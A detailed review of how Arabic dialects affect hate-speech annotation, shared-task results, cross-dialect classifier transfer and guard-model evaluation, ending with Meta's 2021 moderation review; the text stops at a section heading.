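The right label for a post can depend on where the reader comes from. Haj Ahmed and colleagues note that *za'ran* ("thugs") is a strong insult in Lebanon but a weaker one in Syria. L-HSAB includes tweets from both countries, and Mulki and colleagues describe its annotators only as native speakers of Levantine. A Syrian annotator could therefore have labeled a Lebanese tweet as milder than its target would have found it, or the reverse.

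The example shows why a label such as "abusive" is incomplete without information about who used the word and where. A single list of offensive words for "Levantine" would be too strict for Syrians or too lenient for Lebanese. The example is the researchers' observation, not a survey result, so it doesn't show how many words differ in this way.

Annotators also tend to agree less on narrower labels. Zaghouani and Biswas (2025), in *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis*, had several people label 10,000 tweets. Agreement was 0.86 on whether a tweet was offensive, but 0.71 on which kinds of target it attacked, such as religion, gender or origin. The drop was steeper in an earlier dataset of religious hate speech, which Mulki and colleagues review. Annotators agreed 81% of the time on whether a tweet was hateful, but only 55% on which religious group it attacked. They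 seem to find it easier to recognize hostility than to know enough context to identify its target.

### Agreement and the level of dialectness

Keleg and colleagues tested whether annotators agree less when a sentence is further from MSA. They gathered 15 sets of labels from public datasets whose creators had randomly assigned posts to speakers of different dialects. Twelve of the sets cover meaning, such as whether a post is offensive, sarcastic or positive, and the other three cover the post's dialect.

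The researchers automatically scored every sentence for its level of dialectness and sorted the sentences into ten bands, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. For each band, they calculated the share of sentences on which all annotators agreed. In a hypothetical case, if all annotators agreed on 800 of 1,000 sentences in the lowest band and 600 of 1,000 in the highest, full agreement would fall from 80% to 60%.

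In 8 of the 12 datasets about meaning, agreement fell clearly as the level of dialectness rose, often by a large margin. A second analysis using each sentence's exact score instead of the bands found the same pattern in the same eight. In the datasets about identifying the dialect, by contrast, agreement was high for strongly dialectal sentences, which contain more clues to their origin.

The evidence for abuse is weaker. Three of the 12 datasets were about offensive language. Of these, the YouTube comments collected by Alakrot and colleagues showed the clear fall, but the deleted Al Jazeera comments and the news responses did not.

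Splitting the posts by label helps explain this. Agreement fell most consistently on posts that the majority considered *harmless*. An annotator has to understand a whole comment to call it harmless, but may need to recognize only one familiar insult to call it offensive. One YouTube comment scored 0.98 for dialectness but included "you insect", which is also an insult in MSA. All three annotators labeled it hate speech, and they could have done so without understanding the rest.

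This explanation fits the deleted comments, since fewer than a fifth of them are clean. It fits the news responses less well, because 83% of those are inoffensive, yet overall agreement did not clearly fall. Keleg and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that dialect's association with personal matters may bias annotators.

The pattern matters because abuse classifiers learn from harmless posts as well as offensive ones. If labels are least reliable on harmless, strongly dialectal posts, a classifier may learn to flag such posts too often, and a test with the same weakness would not accurately measure how often that happens. Keleg and colleagues point out that even full agreement among annotators does not guarantee a correct label. This is especially true when annotators rely on a single word, because friends in every dialect use insults affectionately.

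The study shows a correlation but lacks the information about annotators needed to tell whether unfamiliar dialect caused it. Strongly dialectal posts may also be more sarcastic or personal, which would make them harder to label even for someone from the same city. To separate the two possible causes, researchers would have to give the same posts to annotators who speak the dialect and annotators who don't.

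### Matching annotators to dialects

Bergman and Diab took about 3,000 Facebook posts from each of ten countries and compared two sets of labels for whether a post should be deleted as hateful or left up. Annotators living in Morocco produced one set, labeling posts from every country. Experts on each country produced the other, which the researchers treated as correct.

The annotators in Morocco were most accurate on Moroccan posts, where they matched the experts 87% of the time. They were also more lenient toward Moroccan posts than toward those from any other country except Saudi Arabia. Bergman and Diab suggest this may be because the annotators recognized jokes and idioms that someone from elsewhere would have taken literally, or because they gave people from their own country the benefit of the doubt.

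Under the first of those two explanations, matching annotators to dialects makes labels more accurate, but under the second it introduces a bias. Misunderstanding is a real risk. The Levantine phrase *ya'tik al-afiya* wishes someone good health, but in Morocco the same words mean roughly "go to hell", so a Moroccan labeling Lebanese posts could mistake thanks for abuse.

The 87% figure is less conclusive than it looks. Experts who labeled the same posts agreed 92% of the time on Moroccan posts but only 64% on Egyptian ones. The Moroccan posts may have been easier to judge. The Egyptian figure also shows that, even with matching, people who know a country well can disagree over what is hateful.

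Sarcasm is a cleaner test because the writer of a sentence knows whether it was sarcastic. In *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, Abu Farha and Magdy (2022) used sarcastic sentences supplied by the people who wrote them, along with ordinary tweets. Keleg and colleagues report that annotators were more accurate in their native dialect. This supports the idea that familiarity improves understanding, but it doesn't rule out leniency when people judge hate speech.

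Bergman and Diab recommend testing annotators on the dialect and its context, sending them posts they are qualified to judge, and letting them skip the rest. They warn against using annotators who know a dialect only from television, which is how many Arabs know Egyptian. If a team can't afford qualified annotators for every dialect, they would prefer that it cover fewer dialects well.

Keleg and colleagues propose cutting annotation costs by sending only strongly dialectal sentences to native speakers, since anyone who reads MSA can label sentences close to it. Software also identifies the dialect of strongly dialectal sentences more reliably. In 6 of their 15 datasets, more than half of the sentences scored below 0.1 for dialectness, so the savings could be large. However, a short insult could have a local meaning but few other signs of dialect, so it might score low and go to someone who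 would misread it.

### Insulting posts and harmful requests

In all of these datasets, annotators labeled what people had written to or about one another. The datasets contain no requests to a model and no model responses, so they can't be used to measure whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests or to calculate a harmful response rate.

Offensive wording often occurs without harmful intent, and vice versa. The Egyptian who politely asks how to read his wife's messages without her knowing uses no offensive words, so a classifier trained on L-HSAB or DziriOFN would be unlikely to flag the request. A user who calls a chatbot a donkey because it got a train time wrong is offensive but isn't requesting anything harmful. A student who asks what *za'ran* means is using an insulting word in a harmless question, which a model should answer.

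The two problems overlap when someone asks a model to write abuse, such as a message to humiliate a journalist. A dataset like *Let-Mi* could supply realistic examples of such messages in Lebanese Arabic. But researchers would still have to write the requests, collect the models' answers and judge them, because a model that recognizes an insult may still agree to write one.

The datasets also cover a narrow range of harm. ADHAR covers four kinds of group hatred and *Let-Mi* covers hostility toward women, while refusal tests also cover topics such as weapons, illegal activity and privacy. Even a classifier that caught every insult in these datasets could miss a request in Moroccan Arabic for help with fraud. The datasets are suited to testing whether a classifier, including a guard model, recognizes abusive language in dialect.

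## What have the shared tasks on offensive Arabic shown?

Shared tasks have shown that classifiers can detect most offensive Arabic posts when the training and test posts come from the same collection. They have produced little evidence about individual dialects because organizers rank teams by a single score for all varieties.

A shared task is a research contest. The organizers release labeled posts, which each team uses to build a classifier. They then release test posts without labels, score each team's predictions, and publish a ranking. In OSACT4, an early contest, teams had six days with the test posts and could submit up to ten sets of predictions. A recent one, ArGuard's *Task B (Task 2)* (2026), counts only a team's last valid submission. Because every team classifies the same posts, the scores are easier to compare than results on separately built regional datasets.

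### Accuracy and macro-F1

Most posts are harmless, so accuracy is a poor way to rank teams. If 50 of 1,000 test posts are hate speech, a classifier that never predicts hate speech is 95% accurate but detects none of those 50 posts.

Its macro-F1 is much lower. F1 combines precision (the share of posts given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of posts deserving a label that get it):

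*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

Precision is 0.95 and recall is 1 for the class "not hate speech", so its F1 is 0.974. The F1 for "hate speech" is 0 because the classifier detected no hate speech. The macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.487.

One OSACT4 entry scored 95.0% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.487 on a test set in which 5% of the tweets were hate speech. It had almost certainly labeled every tweet as not hate speech.

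### Two contests with the same tweets

The two contests of 2020 used the same Arabic tweets, so good results in both count as one piece of evidence. Mubarak, Darwish and colleagues (2020) report in *Overview of OSACT4 Arabic Offensive Language Detection Shared Task* that they took their 10,000 tweets, including the 2,000 for testing, from the Arabic track of OffensEval. OffensEval, which Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues (2020) describe in *SemEval-2020 Task 12*, also covered four other languages.

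Fewer than 2% of Arabic tweets in random samples were offensive, so the organizers needed another way to find enough abuse. The share was 5% among tweets with the particle *ya*, which speakers use to address someone, and 20% among tweets that used it twice, so they kept only tweets with at least two uses. Nearly all dialects use *ya* in insults, so this method shouldn't favor one region much, but it does favor insults addressed to someone over hostile remarks about people who aren't present.

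One native speaker who knew several dialects labeled the tweets. Three others checked 100 of them, half of which were offensive, and agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.92. That sample is too small to show whether the labels are equally good in every dialect.

Fourteen teams entered OSACT4's contest on offensive language. *ALT Submission for OSACT Shared Task on Offensive Language Detection*, by Hassan, Samih and colleagues, describes the winning system, which scored 0.905 by combining neural networks with support vector machines, an older type of classifier. In OffensEval, 53 teams competed. The best system scored 0.9017 using BERT, a language model that turns text into numbers for a classifier, and also translated the meaning of emojis. The runner-up scored 0.9016. The two effectively tied, because correcting a single test tweet would typically change the score by almost 0.001.

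OSACT4 also had a contest on hate speech, which made up 5% of the tweets. The official winning score of 0.952 can't be a macro-F1. The system was 95.9% accurate, which means it made 82 errors on 2,000 tweets. Even if all 82 were false alarms, which lower the score least, macro-F1 would be about 0.85. The 0.952 is probably an average that weights each class by its size, because the system's reported recall equals its accuracy, as happens with that weighting. Citing 95% as the standard for Arabic hate speech detection in 2020 therefore probably means citing the wrong measure. The next best score was 0.823, from AraBERT, a version of BERT for Arabic.

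The winning entry converted dialect words to MSA as part of preparing the text, but the scoring problem makes it impossible to tell from the ranking whether this helped.

### New tweets in 2022

In *Overview of OSACT5 Shared Task on Arabic Offensive Language and Hate Speech*, Mubarak, Al-Khalifa and Al-Thubaity (2022) used 12,698 new tweets, which they found by searching for emojis common in offensive messages. They took the emojis from earlier datasets, including OffensEval's, so the new tweets are not fully independent of those datasets. Crowdworkers gave three judgments on each tweet. About 35% of the tweets were offensive and 11% were hate speech.

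The best of 17 teams scored 0.852 on offensive language by combining the predictions of several models in an ensemble. The best of 12 teams scored 0.831 on hate speech with models trained on several tasks at once. A team from Meta scored 0.832 with its second entry, but only first entries counted.

Sorting hate speech by type was much harder, with a top score of 0.528. The scoring gave equal weight to seven classes, including hate based on disability, which had three tweets in the entire dataset. A system that missed that class could score at most 0.86.

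These results are now mainly of historical interest because the winning systems of 2020 and 2022 used small models trained for classification. Their scores are weak evidence of what current general-purpose models can do.

### General language models enter the contests

By 2025, teams were also fine-tuning commercial chatbot models, which means training them further on the contest's examples. Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *MAHED Shared Task*, ran three contests with 46 entries in total. In the first, the task was to sort 9,843 texts into hate, hope or neither, and 19% of the texts were hate. The top two of its 28 entries scored 0.723 and 0.721, again effectively a tie. The winner combined three Arabic language models, and the runner-up combined fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a simpler classifier, so the general models had no clear advantage here.

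They did better in the second contest, which drew its 8,515 texts from the same three earlier datasets as the first. Systems had to identify the emotion in a text and decide whether it was offensive and, if so, whether it was hate speech. The winning system, described in *Detecting Hope, Hate, and Emotion in Arabic Textual Speech and Multi-modal Memes* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2025), used a separate fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini for each task. It scored 0.831 on offensive language but 0.578 overall, because choosing among 12 emotions lowered its score. Neither result is evidence of a decline from the 0.90 scored in 2020, because the posts are different.

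The third contest was about hateful memes, and a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash won with a score of 0.796. AlDahoul and Zaki also tested two ready-made safety tools, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service, and both missed more hateful memes than their fine-tuned models did. Developers should probably test a general guard model on their own material before relying on it for Arabic.

### Harmful prompts in 2026

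ArGuard moved from what people write to each other to what they ask chatbots. It had one track for hateful memes and another for prompts, and 35 teams took part (Alam, Biswas and colleagues, 2026, *ArGuard Shared Task*). In the prompt track, 22 entries classified prompts as safe or unsafe. Two scored 0.984, the highest score in any of these contests, but the median was about 0.72.

The organizers reused two datasets. All the training prompts came from *ArabicDialectSafety*, which has no Gulf Arabic. The test set also included prompts from AraSafe, which are mostly in MSA. About 80% of the training prompts were unsafe, compared with 49% of the test prompts, so a system that had learned to label most prompts unsafe would flag too many safe ones.

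The change of source greatly affected the scores. *ArabicDialectSafety* reports a score of 0.95 for MARBERTv2, an Arabic model fine-tuned and tested on the paper's own prompts. In ArGuard, an entry that combined three similar Arabic models scored 0.639, and another that used MARBERTv2 and corrected for the different share of unsafe prompts scored 0.863.

Classifiers may also have been able to label prompts by recognizing which dataset they came from. The training and development sets used 3,871 of the 4,832 safe prompts in *ArabicDialectSafety*, which leaves at most 961 for the test. The test has 3,958 safe prompts, so about 3,000 of them must have come from AraSafe. The number of unsafe test prompts, 3,851, almost exactly matches the number of unsafe prompts left in *ArabicDialectSafety*. A classifier that labeled all AraSafe prompts safe and all others unsafe would have a macro-F1 of about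 0.88 and finish fifth. This is an inference from the totals, since the organizers' breakdown of the AraSafe prompts doesn't match them.

One of the two winners, a team called AK_QMUL, fine-tuned a version of Jais to identify a prompt's language variety as well as its safety. The model chose among four labels, "safe MSA", "safe other", "unsafe MSA" and "unsafe other", and the team reported only whether the prompt was safe. The team had few safe MSA prompts to train on, so it added some from AraSafe. Those additions may explain the high score better than the four labels do, because they came from the same source as most of the safe test prompts. *ArabicDialectSafety* found that telling MARBERTv2 which dialect a prompt was in made no difference to its score on safe and unsafe prompts.

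In a second contest, systems sorted harmful prompts into seven types, and AK_QMUL won again with a score of 0.790. The labels are doubtful because the organizers had to fit AraSafe's categories to those of the other dataset. For example, they relabeled 476 "illegal activities" prompts as "bullying", and these made up about half of the 908 "bullying" prompts in the test. Alam and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but say it caused only a few errors.

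The results for general language models were uneven. A team using DeepSeek-V4 scored 0.894 on separating safe from unsafe prompts, the fourth-best entry, but only 0.612 on classifying the type of harm, below the organizers' baseline of 0.687. The second result may partly reflect the labels, since a general model cannot predict that a request about an illegal activity should be labeled as bullying.

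### Scores by dialect

| Contest | Examples | Target class | Entries | Best macro-F1 | Dialect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSACT4, offensive | 10,000 | 20% | 14 | 0.905 | None |
| OffensEval, Arabic | The same 10,000 | 20% | 53 | 0.902 | None |
| OSACT4, hate speech | The same 10,000 | 5% | 13 | 0.823, leaving out the doubtful score | None |
| OSACT5, offensive | 12,698 | 35% | 17 | 0.852 | None |
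| OSACT5, hate speech | The same 12,698 | 11% | 12 | 0.831 | None |
| MAHED, hate or hope | 9,843 | 19% hate | 28 | 0.723 | None described |
| MAHED, emotion and offense | 8,515 | 29% offensive | 11 | 0.578 | None described |
| ArGuard, safe or unsafe | 27,047 | 71% unsafe | 22 | 0.984 | In both source datasets |

None of these rankings gives separate results for each dialect. The mix of dialects in the 2020 and 2022 test data is unknown. ArGuard's organizers had more information, because native speakers had assigned a variety to each prompt in the larger of its two sources, but their ranking still gives one score per system.

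Averaging over classes does not give a rare dialect more weight. Suppose a test has 2,000 posts, 400 of them offensive, and a classifier catches 340 of the 400 and wrongly flags 60 harmless ones. Its macro-F1 is 0.91. If 20 of the offensive posts are Moroccan, the score is the same whether the classifier caught 17 of them, in line with its average, or all 20 are among the 60 it missed.

The team behind *ArabicDialectSafety* did publish separate scores for MARBERTv2, and they show a milder version of this problem.

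| Variety | Test prompts | Safe or unsafe | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 2,328 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Syrian | 1,030 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Moroccan | 469 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Egyptian | 438 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Palestinian | 348 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Algerian | 193 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| All | 4,810 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

*Macro-F1 of MARBERTv2 on each variety.*

Moroccan prompts make up about 10% of the test but account for roughly 40% of the errors on safe and unsafe prompts. The researchers suggest this is because Moroccan vocabulary is further from that of the other varieties and because the training data has less Moroccan Arabic. The second reason is unconvincing, since the dataset has more Moroccan prompts than Egyptian, Palestinian or Algerian ones.

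The prompts may explain part of the gap. In Palestinian and Algerian, every prompt about sexual content is safe and every other prompt is unsafe, so a classifier can get the right answer from the subject alone. Moroccan is a harder test because it has both safe and unsafe prompts about self-harm, violence and harassment. But this can't be the whole explanation, because MSA and Syrian have the same mixture and still score 0.96.

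The contests' error analyses add little about dialect. Zaghouani and colleagues conclude that MAHED's systems often misclassified Gulf and Levantine expressions, and mention gaps in dialect robustness of "up to 34% in error cases". This could mean that 34% of a system's errors involved dialect, or that error rates differed by 34% between varieties. Even the first meaning is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the test was in dialect. If a third of the posts were, about a third of the errors would involve dialect even if it made no difference to accuracy.

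They also credit the winner of the first MAHED contest with capturing variation across dialects, because it combined a dialect model, an MSA model and MARBERTv2. The design is sensible, but the ranking can't show whether it helped with dialect or just benefited from averaging three models. ArGuard's organizers could answer this kind of question for their own contest by rescoring the predictions they already have separately for each variety.

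## Do harm classifiers trained on one variety of Arabic work on another?

A harm classifier trained on one variety of Arabic probably works less well on another, but the size of the loss is uncertain because experiments rarely change the dialect without changing something else too. It is also unclear how well guard models handle dialect. Their developers list Arabic as a supported language and publish one score for it per test, usually on text translated from English, yet most of the Arabic on user-generated platforms is in dialect, as *Transfer Learning Approach for Arabic Offensive Language Detection System* (2021) points out.

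### Training on one dialect and testing on another

One experiment came close to isolating the effect of dialect. In *Content-Localization based Neural Machine Translation for Informal Dialectal Arabic* (2023), researchers machine-translated labeled Spanish text into Levantine and Gulf Arabic and trained a hate-speech classifier on each version. On translated text held back from training, the classifiers were right 69% to 71% of the time. They then tested both classifiers on L-HSAB, the Levantine tweets described earlier. The Gulf classifier was worse at detecting hate in these tweets than in Gulf text, and it missed some hateful sentences that the Levantine classifier caught.

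The drop from Gulf text to L-HSAB is weak evidence about dialect. The Gulf classifier also went from machine translations to real tweets, from Spanish subjects to Lebanese politics, and from one set of labeling rules to another, and any of these changes could have lowered its score. Comparing the two classifiers on the same tweets avoids this problem. Both were trained on translations of the same Spanish posts with the same labels, so their training data could differ only in dialect and translation quality. But the missed sentences are selected examples, so they are evidence that a change of dialect can cause a classifier to miss hate speech, not of how often it does.

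The same reasoning applies to any experiment of this kind. Suppose researchers train three classifiers, test each on three dialects, and get these invented accuracies:

| Trained on | Tested on Levantine | Tested on Gulf | Tested on Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levantine | 88% | 82% | 70% |
| Gulf | 81% | 87% | 69% |
| Moroccan | 72% | 71% | 76% |

The Levantine classifier scores 18 points lower on Moroccan posts than on Levantine ones (top row). But even the classifier trained on Moroccan gets only 76% on the Moroccan posts, so they are hard for all the classifiers. It beats the Levantine classifier there by 6 points, and only those 6 points come from training on the wrong dialect. Comparing classifiers down a column is fairer because the test posts stay the same.

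Even that comparison fails if the training sets differ in more than dialect. L-HSAB contains Levantine tweets, many of them arguments about refugees, while DziriOFN contains Algerian Facebook comments on sport and politics. The label "abusive" also means something different in each dataset. When both are tested on DziriOFN, a classifier trained on DziriOFN would have an advantage over one trained on L-HSAB in all of these respects, so attributing the whole difference in their results to dialect would exaggerate its effect.

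The other changes can have a large effect on their own. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, trained one version of a multilingual guard model on machine-translated conversations and another on real conversations with chatbots. Their main test came from the same English collection as the translated training data. On this test, the version trained on translations scored an F1 of 0.85, and the version trained on real conversations scored 0.65. Dialect can explain little of this 20-point gap, because the scores cover 17 languages. On a group of tests from other sources, both versions scored about 0.75.

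ADHAR, the dataset balanced by dialect, would be a better basis for an Arabic experiment because its platform, subjects and labeling rules are the same for every variety. It has about 850 tweets per variety. If a fifth of those were used for testing, and one classifier got 90% right and another 80%, the margin of error on the 10-point difference would be 7 or 8 points. The experiment could therefore detect a large loss of accuracy between dialects but not a small one. In 2020, *Arabic offensive language on twitter* proposed cross-dialect learning as future work.

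Transfer from MSA matters most to developers, since they usually have MSA data. *ArabicDialectSafety* states that safety filters trained on MSA fail to detect harmful content in the dialects, but it cites another paper for this and doesn't test it. It trained its own classifiers on all six varieties together. Khalak and colleagues studied transfer from MSA, but for sentiment, named entities and parts of speech. Detecting sentiment is the closest of these to detecting abuse, but the tasks differ because a restaurant review can be entirely negative without insulting anyone.

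### Why vocabulary matters

A simple baseline in *ArabicDialectSafety* suggests why transfer should be difficult. It classifies prompts as safe or unsafe using only words, pairs of words and short strings of letters, without any representation of their meaning. Its macro-F1 was 0.93, close to MARBERTv2's 0.95. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to predict most of these labels, and the dialects differ most visibly from MSA in their vocabulary.

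If someone trained this classifier only on MSA, it would get no information from a dialect word with no MSA relative. Matching strings of letters would help with dialect words that share a root with MSA words, and with some variant spellings. MARBERTv2 should transfer better, because its developers pretrained it on about a billion dialect tweets. Before training on any labeled prompts, it may already have learned that a Moroccan word and an MSA word appear in similar contexts. The experiment didn't test whether it transfers better.

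### Missed harm and wrongly flagged speech

A classifier trained on one dialect can miss unfamiliar insults in another and flag harmless phrases as harmful. For example, a classifier trained on Moroccan might flag the Levantine good wish *ya'tik al-afiya* as a curse. A single score doesn't show which error is more common.

In *ArabicDialectSafety*, MARBERTv2 wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless prompts (64) and missed about 2% of the harmful ones (79). The misses outnumber the false flags because the test has about four times as many harmful prompts as harmless ones.

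The classifier did much worse on Moroccan. Judging from its precision, recall and accuracy, it missed roughly 13% of harmful Moroccan prompts and wrongly flagged roughly 13% of harmless ones. It missed about 45 Moroccan prompts, more than half of the total for all six varieties, although only 9% of the harmful prompts are Moroccan. As described earlier, the Moroccan prompts are a harder mix than some of the others. But the training data included Moroccan, and a classifier trained without it would presumably do worse.

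On a real platform, wrongly flagged posts would far outnumber missed ones. About 2% of tweets in random Arabic samples are offensive. If 2% of 10,000 posts were harmful and the Moroccan error rates applied, the classifier would catch 174 of the 200 harmful posts but also flag 1,274 harmless ones, so nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong. The platform could require a higher score before flagging a post, but it would then miss more harmful posts.

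### What guard models learn from and how developers test them

The Arabic in guard models' training data is largely machine-translated. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) introduced a guard model for Arabic and English that gives each answer a score from 1 to 5 for harmlessness and another for how well it fits Arab cultural norms. The team translated English safety examples with Google Translate because language models often refuse to translate unsafe text. A panel of language models scored each example in one language, and the team gave the same score to its translation. After balancing, the safety set had 468,000 prompts with answers. Annotators rated a sample of the translations 4.49 out of 5 on average, though one translation had turned "euthanasia" into "medical abortion".

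The team also tested FanarGuard on translations of five English safety tests. Its two larger versions averaged an F1 of 0.82 in Arabic, compared with 0.83 for the best version of PolyGuard and 0.76 for Llama Guard 3. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a report on the wider Fanar system, describes FanarGuard's Arabic performance as state-of-the-art. These figures suggest that is a slight overstatement, though FanarGuard comes close to PolyGuard with a much smaller model.

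Guard models built for English did far worse in Arabic. WildGuard averaged 0.86 in English but 0.57 in Arabic, and MD-Judge fell from 0.85 to 0.29. These are failures to transfer between two languages, and any drop between MSA and Egyptian would surely be smaller.

FanarGuard's cultural test is closer to real use. Most of its 1,008 questions came from users of Fanar's chat service, some of whom probably wrote in dialect. FanarGuard's scores differed from the average human score by 0.79 points, about as much as the annotators differed from one another. But Fatehkia and colleagues set out to capture differences between Arab and Western norms, not among Arab communities, and they report results for Arabic as a whole.

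PolyGuard's final version combines the two kinds of training data compared above. Of its 1.91 million examples, 1.47 million are machine translations of an English collection, and the rest are real conversations, which may include some dialect. GPT-4o translated the test set. Kumar and colleagues had people check 50 examples in each language, enough to catch a badly broken translation system but too few to draw conclusions about dialect.

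### What "119 languages and dialects" means

Qwen3Guard has the broadest claimed language coverage. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) state in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* that it supports 119 languages and dialects. The model card from Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops it, gives the same number but doesn't name the languages or dialects. The training data has a single entry for Arabic, with about 56,000 of the 1.19 million examples (4.7%). Chinese and English together make up almost half. Because safety data is scarce in most languages, the team machine-translated its original material into 15 more languages.

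The results also give one Arabic score per test, not separate scores for Egyptian, Gulf or any other dialect. However, one test, RTP-LX, has Arabic prompts that are partly in dialect. The largest Qwen3Guard scored an F1 of 0.88 on these prompts, compared with 0.85 for PolyGuard and 0.44 for Llama Guard 4. This is encouraging, but RTP-LX has so few dialect labels that the score could combine excellent results in one dialect with poor results in another.

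The 0.88 score also depends on counting "controversial" as unsafe. Counting it as safe lowers the Arabic score to 0.44, but lowers the English score only from 0.92 to 0.75. Qwen3Guard apparently labeled a much larger share of the toxic Arabic than of the toxic English "controversial". It may have been less confident about Arabic slang, or the Arabic prompts may have been milder.

The stricter setting isn't always better. In a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a newer guard model, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 80.8 in Arabic with the strict setting and 91.1 with the looser one. Treating more text as unsafe can't increase missed harm, so the lower score must come from wrongly flagged text. The two tests therefore favor opposite settings for Arabic.

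HarethahMo's *AraGuard-E4B* describes a newer guard model that covers "Modern Standard Arabic and major regional dialects". Its average macro-F1 over eight Arabic tests was 92.9, compared with 88.1 for Qwen3Guard. One of the tests, AraAlign, has the same name as the synthetic dataset the developer used for training. Even if no example appears in both, AraGuard would have an advantage on text written in the same way as its training data. The model card gives no score for any dialect.

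| Guard model | Arabic training data | Claimed coverage | Arabic result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FanarGuard | Machine translations from English | Arabic and English | 0.82, average of five translated tests |
| PolyGuard | Machine translations and real conversations | 17 languages | 0.83, average of the same tests |
| Qwen3Guard | About 56,000 examples, some machine-translated | 119 languages and dialects | 0.88 on RTP-LX, strict setting |
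| AraGuard | Synthetic | MSA and major dialects | 0.93, average of eight tests |

*The results come from different tests, and AraGuard's is a macro-F1, so only the top two rows are directly comparable.*

A claim that a guard model supports a dialect may mean only that the underlying language model saw some text in that dialect during pretraining. That exposure is useful, but a developer can't infer from it how many harmful requests in Moroccan Arabic the guard model would miss. Measuring that requires labeled Moroccan prompts, scored separately.

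Much of the material for such a test already exists. Abdelnasser and colleagues have 8,270 harmful requests in six varieties, so a researcher could run a guard model on the requests themselves and compare the share it flags in each variety. Because every request is harmful, this would measure only how often the model misses harm. The 520 harmless prompts from the refusal study described earlier could be used to measure how often it wrongly flags harmless prompts in MSA, Egyptian and Levantine.

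### How often guard models make each kind of error

A harm classifier that scores well on translated tests may still do poorly on answers from Arabic chatbots. Abdelnasser and colleagues collected human labels for 1,440 answers, which can be used to calculate how often a classifier misses harmful answers and how often it flags harmless ones.

| Guard model | Missed, of 610 unsafe answers | Wrongly flagged, of 830 safe answers |
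|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 67 (11%) | 153 (18%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 467 (77%) | 32 (4%) |
| PolyGuard | 569 (93%) | 21 (3%) |

Qwen3Guard caught the most harm, but it also flagged safe answers as unsafe. For sex-related crimes, it caught all 33 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 27 of the 87 safe ones. The researchers deliberately drew about half of the sample from answers that at least one guard model had flagged, so wrong flags would be less common among ordinary answers. Since almost every answer was in MSA, the table can't show whether dialect makes either error more likely.

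PolyGuard's result is hard to reconcile with its scores of about 0.8 on translated tests. Familiarity with the test material can't fully explain those scores, because only one of the five tests comes from the collection PolyGuard trained on. Harmful answers from chatbots with safety training may be subtler than the ones in standard tests. The researchers may also have run PolyGuard incorrectly, given how little it caught.

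Standard tests also provide little evidence of how classifiers handle harmless dialect. Fatehkia and colleagues included XSTest, which checks whether a guard model wrongly flags harmless prompts, and FanarGuard scored 0.88 on it in Arabic. But the Arabic prompts are translated from English. They can test whether an English expression that sounds dangerous is still wrongly flagged in Arabic, but they wouldn't include a prompt from an Egyptian who says he is "dying of hunger" and asks for a restaurant.

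### Meta's moderation in May 2021

Wrongly flagged speech had serious consequences on Facebook and Instagram during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. After its Oversight Board recommended a review, Meta, which owns both platforms, commissioned one from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), an organization with expertise in human rights. From September 2021 to April 2022, BSR interviewed Meta staff and people affected by the moderation, and analyzed human and automated decisions, including cases in Arabic and Hebrew.

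BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed posts. The Intercept (2022) reported that users also accumulated "false" strikes for posts that hadn't broken the rules, and that these strikes affected the visibility of their accounts. Lawfare, a legal publication, quotes BSR as attributing effects on Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users both to errors and to Meta's interpretation of its legal obligations. Better dialect classifiers would help only with the errors.

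A modest error rate does more harm when each removal also counts as a strike against the user. Suppose someone writes 40 harmless posts during a crisis, and a classifier removes 2% of harmless posts in that person's dialect. If the errors are independent, the person has a 55% chance of getting at least one false strike. At an error rate of 5%, the chance is 87%.

Dialect was part of the problem in human review. In passages quoted by The Intercept, BSR said that Arabic posts "may not have been routed" to reviewers who understood their dialect, and that Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew speakers to manage the surge in posts. BSR was describing a weakness in the process, not a measured number of misrouted posts. Meta notes in *Due Diligence on Israel and Palestine* that BSR praised its special operations center, whose staff included native speakers of Arabic and Hebrew, but a native speaker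 of Moroccan Arabic can still misread a Palestinian post.

BSR's *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine* made 21 recommendations. Ten were about operations, including sending Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect and region, and improving classifiers. In *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta’s Human Rights Impact*, Sissons (2022), Meta's director of human rights, said the company would implement 10 of the 21 (not necessarily the operational ones), implement 4 in part, and study whether another 6 were feasible. Meta declined the remaining one, which was to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should relate to platforms' policies. Sissons said the changes would take time. These commitments are not evidence that Meta later routed posts by dialect or that doing so reduced mistakes.

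BSR linked errors in automated moderation to human reviewers who knew too little of the language and culture to judge the posts. A classifier trained on wrong decisions will tend to repeat them on far more posts than any reviewer could read. A guard model could have the same problem if the people or models that label its training data misread a dialect. FanarGuard's labels, for instance, came from a panel of language models, and nobody seems to have checked how well those models judge harm in Moroccan Arabic.

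The review doesn't show how often this happens in a language model. It covered public posts during a conflict, moderated under rules on subjects such as praise for violence, while a guard model mostly screens private requests and a chatbot's answers. The consequences also differ, since a user whose request is wrongly blocked usually loses one answer rather than the visibility of an account.

To route each prompt to a guard model trained on its dialect, a developer would also need software that identifies the dialect correctly. That could be difficult, because the identifier used for AraSafe probably mislabeled many prompts.

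## How do developers put Arabic dialects into safety training, and does it help?

Developers of Arabic-centered models now include some dialect in safety training, mostly through translated instruction sets and labeled social media posts. It is hard to tell whether this helps. The reports on Jais 2 and Fanar 2 don't break down their safety scores by dialect, and models that handle dialect better overall don't reliably give safer answers.

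### What the developers disclose

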